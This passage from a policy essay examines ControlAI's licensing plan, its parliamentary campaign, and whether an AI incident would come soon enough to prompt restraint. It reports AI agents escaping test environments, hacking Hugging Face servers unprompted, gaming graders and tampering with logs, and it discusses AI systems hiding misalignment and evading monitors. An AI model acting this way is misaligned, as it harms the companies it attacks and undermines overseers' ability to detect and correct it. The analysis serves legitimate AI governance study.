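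### What Phase 0 would forbid and license

ControlAI's brief for governments lists four prohibitions:

- AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks.
- AI that improves or develops other AI.
- AI that can escape the computing environment its developer has assigned to it.
- "Unbounded" AI, for which the developer cannot make a safety case, meaning a robust argument that the system will not use its dangerous capabilities.

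The rule against escape protects all the others, because limits on a model are useless if it can leave the environment where they apply. Miotti's example was a hacking test that OpenAI gave its o1 model in 2024. A fault made the test impossible to solve as intended, so the model gained control of the surrounding system, started a new copy of the challenge and solved that. It escaped one layer of its confinement, but not the server itself.

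AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, would easily satisfy the rule on unbounded AI because its developer can be fairly sure it will produce only protein structures. It is much harder to be sure what a general chatbot can do, since users may still be discovering new abilities a year after its release. Miotti thinks a company could argue that a general system complies too, for instance by proving that the training data contained no chemistry, but he admits that nobody has yet bounded one.

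The ban on AI that improves other AI has caused the most trouble. Miotti's clearest example of what it should prevent is GPT-4 helping considerably to develop GPT-5, yet he acknowledged that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using their models to speed up their engineers. A reader of the online announcement of *A Narrow Path* predicted that the rule would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. The reply was that it covers only "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimization rather than written by a programmer. Another comment pointed out that these include ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. AI companies therefore still have strong reason to fight the law, since the exemption spares ordinary software firms, which had little reason to oppose it.

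The three licences cover activities that the prohibitions leave legal. To get a training licence, a developer would have to explain how it would reduce the risks and, if necessary, shut the system down. Licensed data centres would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. A data centre at the licensing threshold of 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would have to run continuously for a little over three years to reach the training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the rule covers facilities much too small to do a large training run quickly. ControlAI's American version of the brief would require developers seeking an application licence to declare their product's intended sectors, which suits members of Congress who prefer to regulate AI industry by industry.

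Miotti describes a backstop in case better algorithms make a small training run dangerous. Regulators would compare AI systems with human remote workers on the same tasks, and a system that outperformed the workers would count as having crossed the computation threshold.

A safety board inside the regulator could revise the thresholds and order companies to shut models down. Under the full plan, the regulator could also dissolve a company and auction its assets. Sanders and Casar's bill would similarly subject offending companies to "the corporate death penalty", according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. Giving the board this discretion saves political effort, because legislators need the will for only one large vote and the board can tighten the rules afterwards. However, it also means the industry's lobbyists can try to influence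 a handful of board members instead of a whole legislature.

### National law before a treaty

A country can begin Phase 0 with an institution it already has. Several governments founded AI safety institutes around the time of the 2023 and 2024 summits, and ControlAI proposes turning these into independent regulators. The American regulator would have Senate-confirmed commissioners from both parties and could charge fees to the companies it regulates. An international commission would have little to inspect until its member countries had such regulators.

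Miotti does not want governments to wait for better verification technology either. Data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, so inspectors could start with ordinary visits while engineers develop chips that report how they are used. He argues to reluctant governments that, without an agreement, one nuclear power would eventually have to force another to stop.

Starting with national law means campaigners don't need all the political will at once. The first step takes a majority in one parliament. After that, every country with leading AI companies has to pass a similar law, and then rival governments have to let inspectors in. But the early, easy votes achieve the least. Most of the leading companies apart from Google DeepMind are based outside Britain, so Britain would give up relatively little by going first, and its law alone would prevent little. A US licensing law would prevent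 far more, but the US would also give up far more, so success in Britain is weak evidence that ControlAI can win in the US.

The plan would be even harder to carry out in China, because it calls for regulators with adequate independence from political decisions, which a one-party state is unlikely to grant. But China accepts international inspections at some civil nuclear sites, so it might agree to competent technical inspectors more readily than to an independent agency.

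### A plan without an incident

The executive summary of *A Narrow Path* tells countries to act immediately but mentions no event that would make them do so. Miotti didn't mention one either when he went through all three phases on the podcast. He said that when major governments decide to do something, it generally gets done, and the main thing is for them to decide. The plan describes in detail what a government should do once it is convinced, but not how to convince it, which is the most difficult step.

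Miotti did discuss accidents, but as a way to learn how to build safer machines. Docker had pointed out that inventors often sell a product first, watch it fail and develop the theory later, as happened with the steam engine. Miotti answered that people can learn from a factory explosion or a plane crash because history continues afterwards, whereas a failure of superintelligence could affect all of humanity and leave no "retries". This is a good reason not to rely on accidents to learn how to make AI safe. Legislators might still need an accident before they will vote for licensing, but a fairly small one with a much weaker AI could be enough.

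Miotti's best precedent for acting without a disaster is human cloning, which he says countries banned quickly despite its economic and strategic value. Britain's law supports this. In November 2001 a court ruled that existing legislation did not cover some cloned embryos, and within three weeks Parliament made it a crime to implant one in a woman, although no cloned child had been born. But the government wrote that bill itself, and hardly anyone stood to lose money from it. The cloning of Dolly the sheep five years earlier had also been a public capability milestone. Miotti says the United States bans human cloning too, but Congress has never passed a general federal ban.

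An incident could still help ControlAI. Giftson T (2025), in *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, criticized the plan for vague definitions, for giving states too little reason to join and for a lack of planning for rare, extreme events. ControlAI's British campaign is better prepared for such events than the plan is. According to its *Campaign Statement*, parliamentary lawyers helped ControlAI write a full draft bill, which it presented to the prime minister's office. If an incident made British ministers want a law, they would already have a draft, which most campaigns neglect to prepare.

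### Briefings, signatures and bills

Under its Direct Institutional Plan, ControlAI writes policies aimed at superintelligence, takes them directly to people who can enact them, and asks those people to take a public position. ControlAI states the premise on its website: "Most lawmakers have never heard about superintelligent AI or its risks." If ignorance is the main obstacle, a good briefing can achieve much of what other people expect from a disaster.

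The campaign began in Britain in November 2024. By May 5, 2026, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, 125 parliamentarians had signed its statement after more than 160 meetings. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had found them almost entirely by contacting parliamentarians it didn't know.

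Emails from voters were much less effective than meetings. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* puts the campaign's mailing list at more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain. The British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, which directly brought in an estimated five to ten signatures. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, whereas the campaign needed fewer than two meetings per signature.

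The campaign has since spread, with very uneven results:

| Country | Briefings | Signatures | Steps in the legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Over 150 parliamentarians, and the prime minister's office | 125 by May 2026 | Two Lords debates, a proposed Commons amendment and a private member's bill |
| United States | Over 90 congressional offices by March 2026 | None reported | Sanders and Casar's bill, though ControlAI's part in it is unclear |
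| Canada | Over 100 lawmakers by March 2026, counting Germany | MPs and senators of several parties | Hearings on AI risk |
| Germany | Included in the Canadian figure | One politician listed | None reported |

Most of the briefing figures come from Miotti's own account, *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026). It gives 279 lawmakers briefed by March, and ControlAI's website has since raised that to more than 300. The German campaign is clearly young. An English version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Germany calls protecting Germans a national security priority, but the next sentence says that Canada should negotiate the international ban.

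Nobody has yet turned these signatures into a binding law. The Commons amendment was the first proposed British legislation to recognize superintelligence as a threat to national security. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drafted the bill and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. The bill goes further than the amendment by making it a crime to develop AI that can neutralize or evade human authorities to the point of seriously damaging national security, and by obliging the government to seek a global ban. This would connect Phase 0 to Phase 1 in a single law. But it is a private member's bill, and such bills rarely pass because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack the government's support.

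### What a signature is worth

Signing a statement takes a legislator little effort, and the British one makes a modest demand. It warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, then calls on Britain to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems." A Labour MP who signs it is asking a Labour government to keep its promise. The statement doesn't mention 10²⁵ FLOP, criminal penalties or a 20-year prohibition, so signing it didn't commit the 125 signatories to supporting *A Narrow Path*.

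The Canadian version commits its signatories to more. According to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*, they want Canada to negotiate an international ban on superintelligence, with verification. But they are still asking for negotiations, and the burdens of a ban would come later.

Miotti credits ControlAI's campaign for signatures in Britain with the two Lords debates, and its work in Canada with a series of parliamentary hearings at which he and MIRI's Malo Bourgon testified. Signatories also let ControlAI publish their names and faces, which makes it awkward to change sides later. Some have clearly done more than sign. Ahmed (2026) reported in July, in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, leads ControlAI's push for Britain to recognize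 AI formally as a security threat. Debates and hearings take more effort than signatures, but they impose nothing on AI companies, so the companies have little reason to resist. The signatories' support will really be tested when a whip tells them to vote against their own party's policy.

The same doubt applies to the Statement on Superintelligence, a conditional prohibition that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025 and tens of thousands of people endorsed. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* presents it as a call for controllable tools in fields such as health and energy, not for a general slowdown. Without an AI disaster to bring them together, the signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Obama and Biden. Enterprise AI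 World's *Several Top Names Call for Action* quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying that the argument used to be mostly "the nerds versus the nerds" and that the criticism had now become mainstream.

So advocates can gather wide support without a shock, at least for a principle. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", according to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*. He has a point, since many people who would happily prohibit superintelligence might hesitate over a regulator that can dissolve companies, and Bannon and Rice would probably not agree on who should run it. Support also depends on the wording. Sam Altman signed a one-sentence warning in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, but his name was missing from the 2025 call for a prohibition.

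### Would informed legislators act?

The British record gives ControlAI's premise some support. Miotti reported more than 110 British supporters in March 2026, before Claude Mythos alarmed officials and before the public heard about OpenAI's escaped agents. Persuasion and whatever these supporters had already noticed about AI's progress were enough to win them over. People who have learned how destructive a catastrophe could be can take one seriously before it happens. In a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, a peer retiring from the Lords compared superintelligence to nuclear war, having once had access to information about the destruction such a war would cause.

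The legislators who agree to meet a stranger about human extinction are probably those most open to the idea, so the success rate would fall as ControlAI approached the rest. About 46 MPs, roughly 7% of the House of Commons, had signed in the 16 months to May 2026. At that pace, a majority would take about eight more years, which would be too late if superintelligence arrives near the early end of Miotti's range. The estimate also assumes that everyone who signs would vote for a licensing law.

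Counting MPs can mislead, though, because British governments with a majority usually get their laws through. ControlAI might need to convince only the prime minister and a few colleagues. It has briefed the prime minister's office, which now has ControlAI's draft bill, but ministers have so far not acted. In December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians were calling for binding rules, but the government still maintained that existing rules were sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*.

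The record of an earlier prime minister, Rishi Sunak, makes the premise look weaker. In October 2023 he warned that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He had a comfortable majority and was about to host the first international summit on AI safety. Yet in the same speech he said that Britain would not rush to regulate, and he settled for voluntary promises. He had plainly heard of the risk, so his inaction had some other cause.

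ControlAI could fairly answer that Sunak also called this outcome unlikely, so nobody had really convinced him. But then ControlAI has to both tell legislators about superintelligence and persuade them that the danger is probable and close enough to justify a fight with some of the world's richest companies. A half-hour meeting is much more likely to get a legislator's signature than to persuade them of that.

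If superintelligence is a decade or more away, ControlAI could plausibly get a British licensing law without an incident, particularly after a change of prime minister, and an incident would mostly bring the law forward. An American law would be harder to get. ControlAI had briefed fewer than a fifth of congressional offices by March 2026, the President opposes international control, and a licensing bill would need 60 votes in the Senate. Without American licensing, the plan's 20 years of safety would never begin. If time is short, the plan therefore needs either a president who is already persuadable or an incident that frightens a resistant president into acting.

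## Will a usable incident come in time?

Many people who want to restrain AI expect a disaster to convince others. The essay *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* rejects this view, which it describes as the belief that AI will cause smaller disasters before a really big one, and that people will then do what safety advocates suggest. If superintelligence is close, the plans from MIRI and ControlAI probably depend on this belief being true.

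The argument for expecting an incident in time has three premises:

1. AI will be able to do visible damage before any AI can take control of the world from people.
2. Some of these weaker systems will misbehave openly, or people will misuse them.
3. The gap between the damage and the takeover will be long enough for governments to pass laws and enforce them.

### Damage before control

To take control of the world, an AI would need to break into computers, deceive people, keep itself running, and eventually replace the workers who maintain power stations and chip factories. To shut down a hospital, it would only need to break into computers. AI's abilities are uneven, so a system will probably be able to do serious damage in one field well before it can do everything a takeover requires.

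Small-scale damage has already occurred. In 2025 Anthropic partly disrupted a hacking campaign that its own Claude Code had mostly carried out. Attackers also used AI coding agents to breach nine Mexican government agencies and steal large amounts of private data. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* cites both as cases in which AI ran the attack rather than helping with it.

In July 2026 AI agents attacked a company without anyone asking them to. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises, about a third of which were impossible to solve because of a mistake. Some of the stuck agents looked for ways to cheat, and around 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took full control of one. These agents were far from being able to take over the world.

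An attack that kills hundreds of people is less certain to come in time. Attackers have many targets among hospitals, water systems and power grids, but defenders with early access to a new model can use it to find and patch weaknesses first. Criminals also have little reason to cause a catastrophe. The gang that attacked Colonial Pipeline in 2021 collected a $4.4 million ransom but also drew the White House's attention. Hostile states and terrorists have stronger motives. A cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, though nobody has confirmed that AI played a part.

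A pandemic created with AI's help could easily be deadly enough to galvanize governments, but dealing with it might take up the time they had left to act on AI. As *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out, governments would be struggling with the disease while AI development continued at much the same pace.

A deeper objection is that weak systems fail in ways that reveal little about strong ones. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. The danger of a takeover could stay near zero until an AI is strong enough to succeed, so there may be no smaller version of the disaster to learn from.

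Coverage of the July attack partly supports this. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) treated it mainly as a warning to the people who defend utilities, banks and hospitals. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) asked whether it would finally lead to AI safety regulation. A legislator who accepted Axios' reading could vote for better cyber defences without ever considering superintelligence.

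The objection is strong when the incident is misuse, since a criminal's attack mostly shows what criminals want. It is weaker for the July attack, because the agents made their own plan, divided the work among teams and tried to hide their cheating. The same behaviour would be much more dangerous in a more capable system. But the attack could not show whether anyone could stop such a system, because Hugging Face locked these agents out within days.

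### Open failure or concealment

An AI that wants power and understands its situation has no reason to try to take it while the attempt would probably fail. This is the reasoning behind the line "Superintelligences don't give warning shots" in the book's supplement. Kokotajlo likewise argued in a July interview with 80,000 Hours, summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), that developers cannot simply test for the worst failures, because a misaligned AI might recognize its misalignment and conceal it until it no longer had to. Agent-4 tries this in *AI 2027*, but OpenBrain's researchers catch it first.

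The argument assumes that an AI inclined to deceive people will also be good at it, though it might be bad at it at first. But if a model lies clumsily during training, its developer will probably notice and not release it, and an unreleased model is unlikely to shock anyone. A scheming AI will fail openly only if it is good enough to pass its tests but too rash or confused to wait.

Such a model is plausible because companies often retrain and replace their models. One with unusual goals might expect to lose those goals before it was strong enough to win, and so might gamble on an early attempt despite poor odds. A model with uneven abilities could also overestimate its chances. In cases of misuse, a terrorist chooses when to attack, so the timing doesn't depend on whether the AI would wait.

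OpenAI's agents tried to conceal what they were doing, but did it badly. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task. They then spent five days working out how to fool the system that would score them, and partly succeeded in tampering with their activity logs. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and reported it on July 16, three days before OpenAI's alarm went off.

Other incidents took longer to come to light, and governments can't react to an incident they haven't heard of. In September, independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June. The public therefore learned of this breakout after it had heard about a later one.

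Small failures are now common enough that the second premise seems to hold for them. The UK AI Security Institute reviewed one of its own hacking tests and found unauthorized actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs.

The premise is shakier for larger failures, because the incidents that would change the most minds are also likely to come later. Some researchers have graded warning shots by the share of sceptics each would convince. They suggested that a lesser event might convince a tenth, but that an AI would almost have to attempt a takeover to convince half, because otherwise people could blame one bad system. In *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, one contributor suspects that a really strong warning shot would require an AI able to survive and copy itself in the wild, and that by then the point of no return might have passed.

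### How long the gap would last

Governments can act quickly after a shock, but usually not in weeks. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act about 17 months after the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and the law let some single-hulled tankers keep sailing until 2015. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests ten months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but they had been negotiating since 1958. A reasonable guess is that a law or treaty already largely worked out would take a year and a half to pass or sign, and inspectors would need more time after that.

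Introducing a bill is much faster, but two legislators can do that without persuading anyone else. After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, a 15-page bill about models that escape their safeguards, as the blogger Zvi reports in *AI #179 Part 2*.

Automated AI research could leave governments too little time to act after an incident. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* predicts that once AI can do all of a leading company's coding, it will improve vastly within months or years, mostly by using the same computing power more efficiently. According to Scott Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI in the scenario goes from human level to superintelligence in less than a year. A government that first became alarmed by a human-level AI would have only that long to act.

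Slower progress would help, though perhaps not much. In a summer 2026 update, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was advancing at roughly 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, nine months pass between the first superhuman coder and superintelligence. At 75% of the scenario's speed, that would take a year, still less time than Congress took to respond to the oil spill.

However, an incident can happen before human-level AI arrives, as those of 2026 did, so governments also have whatever time remains before AI research is automated. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 455* that he had reluctantly come to believe that AI research would soon be automated from end to end (Clark, 2026).

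The AI Futures Project publishes dates for a narrower milestone, when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the milestone three to five years later than the team's earlier models had. According to FutureSearch, several other well-known forecasters also moved their dates later during 2025. About three months after that model, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than the two forecasters expected.

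The summer update includes a simple model of when coding will be fully automated. Kokotajlo estimates that AI already makes a leading company's programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 times their unaided speed. He expects this gain to double every five months and thinks full automation will come when programmers are 20 times as fast, a gain of 19 times. Getting from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts full automation in the spring of 2028.

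If AI makes programmers only 1.2 times as fast today, the gain would have to grow from 0.2 to 19 for full automation. That takes between six and seven doublings, or about 33 months at five months each, which moves the date only to the spring of 2029. The date is more sensitive to the doubling time. If the gain doubled every ten months instead, full automation would come in early 2030, even using Kokotajlo's estimate of the present speed.

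Other forecasters expect AGI later. Users of the prediction site Metaculus gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts in April and May. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050.

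| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | July 2026 | AI research fully automated | End of 2028 |
| Lifland | Early 2026 | Coding fully automated | Mid-2030 |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | AGI | 2033 |
| Expert survey | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Under the survey's definition, AGI must outperform 90% of professionals in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most of the panel must agree that it exists. An AI could be dangerous well before it meets that definition. The experts may also be underestimating the pace of progress. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the testing group METR had measured Claude Mythos at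 3.1 hours.

The AI Futures Project's summer forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so their dates may be too early as predictions. They are still the right dates for estimating how long governments have if they do nothing.

### Bensinger's estimates

In *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a June 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, lc argued that governments would clamp down if an AI laboratory caused a major disaster. Rob Bensinger of MIRI joined the discussion and was much more doubtful. In an exchange from about the same time, he gave numerical estimates of the chance of a warning shot, by which he meant an AI disaster that meets the September 11 yardstick of roughly 300 deaths or more.

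Bensinger gave a 12% chance that such an event would happen at all. He put the chance of one more than six years before AGI "destroys and/or saves the world" at 6%, and the chance of one during the last six years at 10%. These add up to more than 12% because both could happen, which implies a 4% chance of both. He warned that his numbers were unreliable and that colleagues at MIRI would give completely different ones. He also worried that the disaster might come six weeks before the end rather than six years.

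Under his definition, no warning shot happened in 2026. The Hugging Face attack required an emergency response, but it killed nobody and did no major damage. The year's events therefore neither confirm nor refute his 12%.

But the time that has passed since 2022 weakens the more hopeful part of his estimate. If the outcome comes before December 2032, a disaster can no longer precede it by more than six years. On Kokotajlo's and Lifland's timelines, probably only a late disaster is still possible. The chance of a late one now looks higher than 10%, because AI agents attacked real companies unprompted in the 2026 incidents, and a similar swarm might reach a hospital next time. On short timelines, though, such a deadly warning shot would leave little time before the outcome.

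Another forecaster, who also expected fairly fast progress, put the chance of at least one warning shot at 75%. His estimate probably differs mostly because he defined warning shots to include events that merely frighten people about AI. The Hugging Face attack surely meets that definition.

### Multiplying the chances

A usable incident has to occur, come early enough and lead to restraint. The chance of all three is the product of each one's chance given those before it. Suppose each year has a 20% chance of an incident large enough to move governments, governments need 18 months to act on it, and one early incident in five leads to restraint. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates. The columns show how the result changes with the time left before the point of no return.

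| | 2 years left | 5 years left | 10 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| An incident occurs | 36% | 67% | 89% |
| It comes early enough, if it occurs | 29% | 81% | 95% |
| It leads to restraint, if early enough | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| All three | 2% | 11% | 17% |

With two years left, an incident helps only if it happens in the first six months, because after that governments can't finish in time. With five years left, the chance of restraint is about five times as high as with two. Going from five years to ten adds much less, since an early incident is already likely and the main obstacle is how governments respond to it. Even a guaranteed early incident would give only a 20% chance of restraint.

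This is a problem for MIRI and ControlAI, because their plans most depend on an incident when time is short, which is when one is least likely to help. On a ten-year timeline, a usable incident would probably occur, but their plans would depend on it less.

The speed of the response matters most on short timelines. If governments needed only nine months, the two-year result would rise from 2% to 5%, while the ten-year result would hardly change.

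Assuming a steady risk of 20% a year probably overstates the chance of a usable incident in time. More capable AI can do more damage, so incidents would be more likely late in the five years, when they are least useful. If the risk doubled every year while the five-year chance of an incident stayed at 67%, the chance of an early one would fall from 54% to 31%, and the five-year result from 11% to 6%.

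Multiplying other people's guesses gives even lower figures. Bensinger imagined a warning shot in 2023 with AGI arriving in 2050, and gave it only a 3% chance of making the situation a lot better. Multiplied by his 6% chance of an early warning shot, that comes to about 0.2%. The forecaster who gave 75% multiplied it by a 50% chance that safety advocates would have a good plan ready, a 35% chance that they would have the influence to carry it out, and a 5% chance that the plan would turn doom into a good outcome, and got 0.66%. Bensinger's 3% was for a large improvement on odds of survival that he set at only 1%, and the other forecaster's 0.66% was for averting doom and reaching a good outcome. An incident could lead to restraint without achieving either, so neither man's figure is an estimate of the chance of restraint.

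Multiplying guesses like this can also mislead. People seldom give a single step a probability near 100%, so a long enough list of steps makes almost anything look unlikely. The steps may be connected, since an incident that kills thousands is more likely to produce a law than one that kills dozens. The table also leaves out the possibility that several small incidents together have an effect that none could have alone.

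The timing is easier for a government AI project of the kind Aschenbrenner expects. A president who wanted to take over laboratories could start with existing powers, such as those in the Defense Production Act, and might need three months instead of 18. With two years left and the other inputs unchanged, the chance that an incident leads to such a project is 6–7%, about three times the chance that it leads to restraint.

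## Would an incident lead to restraint?

An early incident helps the plans for a halt or for licensing only if governments respond by restraining AI development. They might not, for three reasons. People may not blame AI for the incident. They may blame AI but decide they need more of it to defend against the next attack. Or they may be so used to bad news about AI that they hardly notice the incident.

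To illustrate how these failures could add up, suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 incidents happen early enough to matter and people blame AI for 60 of them. Half of those 60 mainly create demand for AI defences. In a third of the remaining 30, the alarm fades before any law passes. That leaves 20 of the original 100, which matches the one-in-five chance of restraint used in the earlier estimates.

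### Pandemics, weapons and cyberattacks

In 2026 the researchers who proposed the eight conditions for a successful warning shot applied them to several possible disasters and found it quite plausible that none would produce an adequate response.

A pandemic created with AI's help would certainly be shocking enough. Covid caused between 15 and 35 million excess deaths. But scientists still disagree about how Covid began and where the 1918 flu came from. Even if investigators traced a new virus to a terrorist, they would have to show that AI had made a real difference, and the virus might contain no sign of AI's involvement.

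The AI company's records might help if they included the conversations in which the terrorist asked for advice. But Anthropic and OpenAI would probably keep those conversations only if their safety filters had flagged them, and a filter that failed to stop the terrorist might also have failed to flag anything. The terrorist could also spread the work over several accounts, or avoid monitoring by running a downloadable model on a private computer. Even if the company found something, it might not disclose it.

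Clear proof might not produce a backlash either, because doctors would probably be using AI to develop treatments for the same disease. A health minister would find it hard to propose a halt to AI development during that work.

Military uses of AI tend to make armed forces want more of it. Since 2017, the American military has been developing its Maven Smart System, which helps find targets, and an estimated 80,000 personnel now use it. Image recognition made targeting ten times as fast, and language models then increased that speed another fivefold. Generals can easily see why this is useful, but most voters don't notice it because much of the work is secret and the improvements came gradually.

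Armed robots are more visible. Ukraine's defence ministry reported nearly 24,500 missions by ground robots in the first quarter of 2026, and in April Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines. Outside Ukraine, the news mostly reached people who follow the defence industry. The Ukrainian General Staff credits robots with cutting casualties by up to 30%, so foreigners who notice may well want the same machines for their own soldiers. Robots breaking up a protest in a wealthy democracy would cause more outrage, but people would probably blame the police and the manufacturer, and might overlook the laboratory that trained the underlying AI.

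A subtler military case is AI-written software that lets one drone beat ten others with similar hardware. A country without the software might want a treaty once its spies understood how far behind it was, but the country that had it would be tempted to invest more. MIRI's proposed halt needs both the United States and China, so an incident that frightens only the weaker of the two would not help much.

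A cyberattack on infrastructure is more likely to attract both attention and blame. The Colonial Pipeline attack got far more attention than the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, although the hackers never touched the pipeline's controls and the attack in Ukraine was more sophisticated. A second attack there in 2016, which briefly took a substation near Kyiv offline, also got little attention abroad. The researchers infer that disruption to everyday life matters more than technical skill. That is plausible, but location may also have mattered, since the American drivers who noticed petrol queues at home might have ignored the same queues in Ukraine.

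Investigators can sometimes tell quickly that attackers used AI. In the breach of Mexican government agencies, they could tell from how fast the attackers changed their code. A more likely obstacle to restraint is that governments would respond only with better defences. Within three weeks of the Colonial attack, federal officials ordered pipeline companies to report cyber incidents and review their security, which put the burden on the industry that had been attacked. Anthropic has already argued that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it crucial to defenders. That argument would become less persuasive if attacks kept succeeding. But if a hostile state were responsible, the public would direct most of its anger at that state.

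| Event | Would people blame AI? | Likely demand afterwards | Risk of habituation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pandemic | Hard to prove | Vaccines and monitoring, with AI's help | Low |
| AI in military command | Few people would see it | More military AI | High |
| Armed robots | Perhaps, but mainly police and manufacturers | More robots, to spare soldiers | High |
| AI-written drone software | Probably | More investment, at least by the leader | Lower if it is a sudden leap |
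| Cyberattack on infrastructure | Probably | AI defences | High, unless the damage is unusual |

### Covid and gain-of-function research

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use Covid to argue that even an enormous shock can leave a known danger in place. Their example is gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses and other pathogens, sometimes making them deadlier or more infectious, to prepare for what might evolve naturally. They take no position on whether a laboratory accident started the pandemic, but they argue that even a remote chance of it should have been enough to get the riskiest experiments banned, because few researchers do them and the benefits have been negligible. In August 2025 they wrote that this research continued "largely unfettered" around the world.

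The American position has since changed, after a long delay. The Biden administration announced stricter oversight in May 2024, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024). President Trump ordered a new policy in May 2025, but the White House missed its deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the government, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The policy came out in July 2026. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

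The prohibition covers federal funding. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the health department's preparedness agency, adds that the policy still allows the development of essential medical products. For now, the ban does not cover private research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that officials will explore further rules for private research, and that agencies were due to implement the policy in mid-November. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who supports tighter control, thought the result could be anything from too permissive to too restrictive, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The policy's only provision on AI sets up a group to monitor its use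 in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

There is still no worldwide ban. RAND's *The Pandemic Accord's Dangerous Blind Spot* (2025) found that only three countries with maximum-containment laboratories had national policies for supervising legitimate research that others could misuse. *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office, counted 19 countries with such laboratories. It also compared the safety rules of ten G20 members with American ones and found wide differences.

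More than six years passed between the start of the pandemic and a ban on funding in one country. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism, particularly because gain-of-function research ought to be much easier to restrain than AI. It employs few people and makes hardly anyone rich. The US government can also stop much of it by withdrawing grants, whereas the leading AI companies raise their own money and barely depend on grants.

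The comparison with Covid is a weaker guide to what would follow a clear AI accident, because the cause of Covid is in dispute. In the summer of 2014, dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control risked exposure to live anthrax, and a scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom. Nobody fell ill, but by October the White House had paused new funding for some gain-of-function studies of influenza, SARS and MERS, and the pause lasted three years. Critics of the research had been campaigning since 2011, so they had a demand ready. These undeniable near misses led to restraint within months, while a pandemic of uncertain origin took years. An AI near miss with a clear record of what went wrong might get a faster response than a far deadlier event whose cause experts could dispute.

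### September 11 and Iraq

After September 11 the American government acted on a huge scale, partly against Iraq, which had not carried out the attacks. Yudkowsky and Soares draw on this precedent when they hope to turn a minor AI disaster into a ban on superintelligence.

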